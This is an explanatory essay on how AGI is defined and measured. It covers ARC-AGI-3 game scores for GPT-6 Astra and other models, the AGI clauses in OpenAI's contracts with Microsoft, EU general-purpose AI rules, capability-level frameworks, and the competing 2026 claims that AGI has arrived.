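ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced puzzles with 135 small games. An agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. Each game has several levels that combine its mechanisms in harder ways, so what an agent learns on the first level should help on the second. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models and 55 private ones for the contest.

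The scoring is closer to Chollet's formula than before, because it measures experience directly as the number of actions an agent takes. For each completed level the score is

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a limit of 115 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an agent 100. The agent scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more. A very low score can therefore mean either that an agent failed or that it blundered its way to success.

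When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51 percent. That spring ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus had identified the action that rotated the bucket by its fourth step and the one that applied paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan.

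In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions, though it had wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking. GPT-5.5 often misidentified an unfamiliar game as a well-known one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Similarly, the Atari network learned Robotank more slowly because it carried over unsuitable knowledge from its training on other games.

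In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this scandalous for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures, but the comparison was out of date within two months.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from September 2026, both from the same trained model on the same semi-private games. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the software also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed it when it grew too long.

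| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, standard setup | Cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did well at every level of effort when its reasoning was kept. When its reasoning was discarded, more effort improved its results a great deal and usually made the run cheaper, presumably because a model that learns a game sooner needs fewer moves.

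ARC Prize set a human baseline by having about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With its reasoning kept and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. They had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after AI could finish the games.

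Astra's notes suggest how it did this. For each game it invented a shorthand, which ARC Prize compares to algebra. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Other notes give rules for how objects interact. Together, the notes form a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because Astra could use them to predict what an action would do. Opus 4.7 had failed to do this with the bucket.

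These notes complicate the representation-based definition, because Astra's shorthand for one game is useless in the next and so is not an encoding that serves many tasks. Astra's general ability is to construct a suitable encoding after a few dozen moves. Newell and Simon's programmers had to construct one by hand for every puzzle they gave GPS.

People seem to explore somewhat differently from language-model agents. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) revived Newell and Simon's method by asking people to think aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3. Both people and agents often tested specific hypotheses, but people tried things without a hypothesis more often than agents did.

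### Where the system ends

Astra's weights were the same for its two best scores, so they cannot explain the 37-point difference. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of the bucket game when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed long records. No leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

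If "the system" means the trained network, both of Astra's scores belong to the same system, and the lower one mostly reflects a handicap. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play badly, but that would not mean the person was bad at learning. If "the system" means everything between the screen and the action, as Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent implies, ARC Prize tested two systems, and one performed much better.

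ARC Prize keeps both setups and uses them to measure different things. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparison fair. The organisers also think a future AGI should be able to manage with that interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

Chollet's formula is a reasonable way to decide which additions should count as part of a learner. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so it adds hardly anything to the priors. Other software adds more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent without changing its weights.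 The procedure's designers knew a good way to approach such games, and their knowledge became part of the system's priors. Astra deserved more of the credit when it later developed a similar method in its own notes.

Tools raise the same difficulty. In one test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

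### Scores in December 2026

By late November several companies had models that nearly completed all three tests. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
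| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The last two models solve most of the puzzles but score very low in the games. Finding a rule from examples that someone else has chosen is evidently a different skill from choosing what to try, although the setup may account for part of the difference in scores.

The setup still affected the scores of the strongest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it. Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2 percent, so which model ranks first also depends on the setup.

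ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Entries run without internet access on limited hardware, which excludes the commercial models, and winners must publish their code. Yi-Chia Chen came first on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, and the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

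Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a compressed open model. Its agents are not trained on the test games, but they keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Everything they learn about a game is therefore in those files and in the text they are working from.

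### Practice, cost and closed worlds

A model can score well on ARC-AGI-3 by learning efficiently or by having practised on many similar games. The organisers guard against such practice with hidden games, which ARC Prize (2026) says make memorisation impossible. But a developer could generate thousands of grid games with different rules and train a model to explore them. The model would still have to learn each hidden game, but some of its skill at learning them would come from that training.

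Chollet's formula would include this practice in its denominator, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions inside the game. Astra's result shows that it needs less experience of a new game than most people do, but not that it has higher skill-acquisition efficiency, because nobody has measured the rest of the denominator. People also start with a lifetime of experience, often including video games, and whatever evolution gave them. The test assumes that people and models both have the few basic concepts it requires, but a model may have far more relevant knowledge.

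Much smaller systems give a better idea of what a learner can do with little data. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in 2025, has only 76,000 weights. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These systems are far less skilled than GPT-6.2 but may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Vakde considers the tests unsolved for anyone who cares about learning from few examples.

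Programs can also replace data with built-in knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a system with no neural network that searches for short programs using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. That is extremely cheap, but a full accounting of the system's efficiency would include the detectors, because they are priors.

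Chollet's main formula includes neither money nor computing power, so cost is a separate kind of efficiency. ARC Prize nevertheless shows cost next to score, and its *Leaderboard* once listed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run in the table above cost more than that. The 99.9 percent run cost about $340 per game over 55 games. Human players were paid about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly nineteen times as much as a person who completed the game. This expense is a strong objection to using Astra to play such games, but a weak objection to Astra's generality, because prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly.

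The games are a more serious limit. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite end, and the whole world fits on a small grid. A manager may get different results from the same action, and may never find out whether the goal was right. Success in the games probably carries over to some harder problems. The organisers argue that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude drew on the same abilities of planning, memory, exploration and finding goals. But mathematics also has fixed rules and a definite standard of success, so this example does not answer the objection.

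ARC Prize gives these limits as its reason for not calling Astra AGI, in the same month that OpenAI said AGI might have arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can", as efficiently as a human. A benchmark can only reveal a remaining gap between AI and people, so completing one proves that this particular gap has closed. In December 2024, Chollet proposed that no gaps will remain, and AGI will have arrived, when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

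ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not be able to apply that test. Its designers want tasks that require inventing new ideas, which most people also find hard. If ordinary people do badly too, a low AI score would reveal something AI cannot do, but would not show that AI is less general than they are.

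## Definitions of AGI in contracts, laws, forecasts and company claims, 2018–2026

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft made a deal under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI, so they needed a way to tell whether OpenAI had built it. Legislators and forecasters later faced similar problems. Contracts and forecasts have mostly used the objective-based definition, because outsiders can observe whether a system achieves a goal. Legislators came closer to the representation-based definition, because they wanted rules for models that nobody had yet put to a particular use.

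### OpenAI's charter and its agreements with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition affects when OpenAI must keep a promise in the charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious competitor that comes close to building AGI first. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

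"Most" could refer to kinds of work, hours or pay, and these can give different answers. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of pay | Does AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Building, repair and transport | 35% | 25% | No |
| Care | 25% | 15% | No |

AI outperforms people at most of this work when the work is measured by pay, but not when it is measured by hours. The same system could later fail by both measures without changing, if cheap AI drove down the price of office work until that work made up less than half of all pay.

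Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter includes a value judgement (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, childcare counts if a nanny is paid to do it, but perhaps not if a parent does it unpaid.

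The charter's wording was too vague for a contract. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when AGI had been achieved. Under a 2023 agreement, according to documents The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that OpenAI was far from that level of profit, having reportedly burned through $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion.

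A profit test fits neither definition of generality, because a program that only placed advertisements could pass if it earned enough, and a system that could do any job might fail if competitors sold the same ability cheaply. The test protected investors and accountants could check it, but Microsoft's own researchers used the term AGI very differently. In March 2023 they described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

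Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025 requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
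| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Simon Willison, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). In April, OpenAI had published new principles that put less emphasis on a future AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

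The contract is a useful test of whether anyone can apply a definition of AGI when billions of dollars are at stake. The two companies tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and eventually replaced them with calendar dates.

### General-purpose models in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" but has no category for AGI. It defines general-purpose models as those that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical way to make them.

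The Act's requirement that a model perform a wide range of tasks comes from the same idea as the objective-based definition. Its requirement that others be able to build on the model is closer to the representation-based definition, and to what Stanford researchers meant by "foundation model" in 2021. The Act requires no comparison with humans, so a model can count as general-purpose even if no one would call it AGI.

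This suits the Act's purpose, because a developer may release a model without knowing whether a bank or a hospital will use it, and a defect in the model may affect hundreds of products. The Act therefore gives some duties to the model's developer, such as documenting how the model works, and others to the companies that build products with it.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission published a rule of thumb in 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

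6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in training.

Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion word fragments took an estimated total of about 3.2 × 10²³ calculations, so GPT-3 would be above the threshold. The Commission allows exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times the threshold.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to check but is a poor measure of the breadth of its abilities. As training methods improve, developers can produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so the threshold will miss models it was meant to include. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 review by Sun, Parker and colleagues, describes a proposal by Burden and colleagues to judge generality instead by abilities including comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning.

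The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, also covers general-purpose AI. It defines this as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, with no threshold for computing power. It notes that people often adapt such systems to particular fields. The 2024 interim edition had explicitly included models adaptable to many tasks, and gave AlphaFold 3 as an example.

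AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins, DNA and other molecules. The Commission's rule of thumb would not count it as general-purpose, because it generates neither language nor pictures. Morris and colleagues classified its predecessor, AlphaFold, as narrow. Calling AlphaFold 3 general-purpose makes more sense under the representation-based definition, because an encoding of molecules that is useful for designing drugs may also be useful for designing enzymes. That encoding is general within molecular biology, much as Othello-GPT's encoding of the board was general within Othello.

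Legislators also have to define the thing they call general. Sun and colleagues found that regulations define "general-purpose AI model" without first clearly defining "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its design and trained weights, and a system also includes the surrounding software, such as the interface. By these definitions, GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from one model in two systems.

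The distinction can determine who is legally responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had elicited the material.

### Levels and profiles of ability

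Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaced a single threshold with five grades of performance, each with a narrow and a general version.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
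| Expert | At least as good as the top 10 percent | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 percent | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish. To reach a general level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what many people already meant by AGI.

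DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" treats autonomy separately from capability, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as an adviser. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the definition. A system that outperformed every lawyer but answered only when asked could rank high on DeepMind's scale without being AGI under the charter.

DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as attention, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic ones. Like the earlier scheme, the framework assesses what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Kahn reports that an AGI would have to match the median person in all ten faculties. DeepMind also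 offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests covered worst.

Most people would fail a test that requires at least median ability in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but it is still well below half. The standard is acceptable if the aim is a system with no serious weakness, but a system that met it would be more evenly capable than most people, so calling it "human-level" could be misleading.

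Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition of AGI from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organised. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Their website gives totals only for these two models, and newer models have long since surpassed both.

Researchers have tested the theory extensively on people, but it does not settle how to score a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The broader list includes smell, touch and bodily coordination. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), researchers still have to choose how to adapt human tests and combine the results. They also have to decide what counts as memory.

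Current systems can write notes to themselves and read them later, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of such substitutes and warned that a model processing very long inputs can appear to have a memory it lacks. By contrast, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman considered it a detail whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad", as long as it can learn and adapt to its user.

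Brockman is right under the objective-based definition if the notes work as well as memory. If an assistant can correctly recall a client's instructions from last March, the client has no reason to care where it stored them. But notes may not be enough for skills that are hard to put into words. A violinist could not pass on a year's improvement in a notebook. Under the representation-based definition, a change to the encoding itself would count for more than notes.

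### How an average hides a missing ability

Suppose system A scores 90 percent on each of nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, storing memories, while system B scores 80 percent on all ten. A has the higher average, 81 percent to 80, even though it forgets everything it learns each day, which would rule it out for most jobs.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He uses a family of averages,

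Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the score on ability i, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and n is the number of abilities. The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

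| Method | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 81 | 80 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 23 | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's score | about 34 | 80 | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58 instead of 57.) His method ranks B far above A, as most employers would. With this method, a small improvement in a missing ability can also raise the overall score a lot. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would go from 16 to about 55.

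However, the 24 percent depends on an arbitrary number. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 40 instead of 16 with a floor of one percent, and about 4 with a floor of one trillionth. Nobody can measure whether a model's memory is a millionth or a trillionth of a person's, so a figure that depends on the difference is not very informative.

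Fourati supports his score by pointing out that GPT-5 got about 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. Leading models now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show they have gained the long-term memory GPT-5 lacked.

His criticism of averaging is still correct. The simplest remedy is to report all ten scores, since a single total is necessary only for declaring that AGI has been achieved. A buyer who needs a system that remembers clients can then check the memory score, which a buyer who needs a translator can ignore.

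### How wording changes forecasts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

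The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead, it was 69 years later. That gap is about five times the 13 years by which the forecast for "every task" had moved closer since the previous survey, in 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

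The survey's question order and wording may have contributed to the difference. Grace and colleagues asked the occupations group about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all occupations, which probably made the obstacles easier to imagine. "Task" also suggests something short and self-contained, while "occupation" suggests months of responsibility for other people. A respondent may be able to imagine AI writing any document a lawyer writes, but not running a law firm.

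For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a different milestone. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery but requires much better than average performance in all the others. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions.

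These dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, a condition that headlines omit when they report only the year. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will, most likely around 2050. The forecaster can truthfully answer "2050" to the Institute's question, but would have to answer "after 2100" if asked by what year the milestone will more likely than not have arrived.

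The year 2047 appears in both surveys, but that doesn't mean they agree. Grace and colleagues asked about all tasks, including physical ones, and got their answers before most of the progress that the 2026 panel had seen. Both surveys defined AGI by objectives, as forecasts almost have to, because people can check whether AI outperforms accountants but would struggle to agree on when one encoding began to serve enough tasks.

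### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary that AI had reached human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and judged it by behaviour, as people do with each other. They did not require perfection or ability at every possible task, because no person has either. Nor did they require a system to resemble a human or have a body.

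They sorted the evidence into three levels: holding a conversation and passing school exams, performing at an expert's level in several fields, and making discoveries beyond any human's. They thought current models had reached the second level, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on less evidence than this. Their evidence included a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time.

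This is a strong argument against definitions that most people would fail, but a weaker one when a model has a different mix of abilities from a person. An adult who can explain tax law can almost always remember a conversation from last week, so the first ability is good evidence of the second. That inference is less reliable for a machine, as GPT-5's lack of long-term memory showed.

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had been achieved, and added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value. Kahn observes that this test is narrower than most definitions of AGI. Later in the interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

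OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return, working directly in the software people use. Brockman told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model" and that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but he left users to decide. The Next Web (2026) connected his claim with OpenAI's other definition of AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans".

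In an interview with Stratechery recorded before the launch, Brockman called the definition of AGI "blurry" and expected that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. He was especially impressed by Astra's use of computers. Astra could look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, while earlier agents could work only with programs for which someone had written a special connection. Under the objective-based definition, this kind of evidence matters most, because one skill gives the system access to many settings.

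It is less clear that Astra met the charter's definition. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI did not include its own test of economic work in the launch materials. OpenAI did publish results from other tests of practical work, on which Astra was far from perfect.

In September, three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." The post, reproduced in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, contains no definition of AGI. Huang was evidently using the term in a different sense than in March, when he said AGI had already been achieved. He also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

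The AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Nilsson's employment test and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test, and that no generally accepted one exists.

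Astra's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. A company can have a very broad set of abilities spread over several systems without any one of them being general.

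The comparison also included ten tasks chosen by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Few people could complete eight, so failure would not show that a system was less general than a person.

Other experts rejected the claims about Astra for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He also thought that the "general" in AGI probably meant there would never be a single test for it. Johnson argued that nobody could say whether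 Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. She said that "smarter than humans" did not help either, unless people specified which humans, at what, and with which tools.

| Speaker | Position | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Human-level AI exists | Breadth and depth of ability, judged by behaviour |
| Huang, March | AGI has been achieved | Building a company worth $1 billion |
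| Brockman, September | "I think we're there" | Generally smarter than humans, and able to learn and adapt |
| Huang, September | AGI has arrived | None given |
| Walsh, September | Very doubtful | All human cognitive abilities |
| Johnson, September | Impossible to judge | None is stable enough |
| ARC Prize, September | Astra is not shown to be AGI | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently |

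Chen and Walsh could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because if an eight-year-old had even a trivial advantage over Astra, it would fail Walsh's standard but not Chen's. Nobody in the table relied on the representation-based definition. Brockman came closest when he talked about learning, but he explicitly set aside how a system stores what it learns.

OpenAI's president used the term AGI to introduce a product. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

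### Whether AGI should be a goal

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that sharing AGI as a goal without agreeing on what it means creates an illusion of consensus. For example, two laboratories may both say they are building AGI when one is trying to automate office work and the other to understand the mind, and neither has to defend its choice of goal.

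Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the vagueness of "AGI" also makes for poor science, because claims about progress towards it are hard to refute. They use the term "generality debt" for decisions that developers postpone by promising generality. The developer of a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency has to decide who will use it, which mistakes are acceptable and how to test it. The developer of a general assistant can postpone these decisions, although a hospital may end up using the assistant for the same job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more of the people whom AI affects help choose them.

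One reply is that researchers with specific goals can overlook what a broad system might do. GPT-2's first translations were poor, so a laboratory that wanted only a better translator would have had good reason to abandon the approach. The belief that one system should be able to do many things encouraged OpenAI to continue, and today's translation software benefited.

That example supports research on generality, but it doesn't show that AGI is a useful name for the goal. Researchers can study how far a model's abilities transfer without agreeing on when it becomes AGI. LeCun and his colleagues, who also want to abandon the term, still aim for systems that can learn a very wide range of skills.

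Another reply is that several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and regulators and the public need common terms to describe their progress, as Morris and colleagues argued. A list of separate applications could miss a risk that comes from one system having many abilities. For example, an agent that can find software flaws, write persuasive messages and rent computers is more dangerous than three programs that can each do one of these things.

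Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this and still object to a single threshold. The European Union regulates general-purpose models without specifying when one would become AGI, and a profile of ten abilities can show that a system's memory has improved without anyone deciding whether the whole system is AGI. Their objection is strongest where a decision depends on the label alone, as one once did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.
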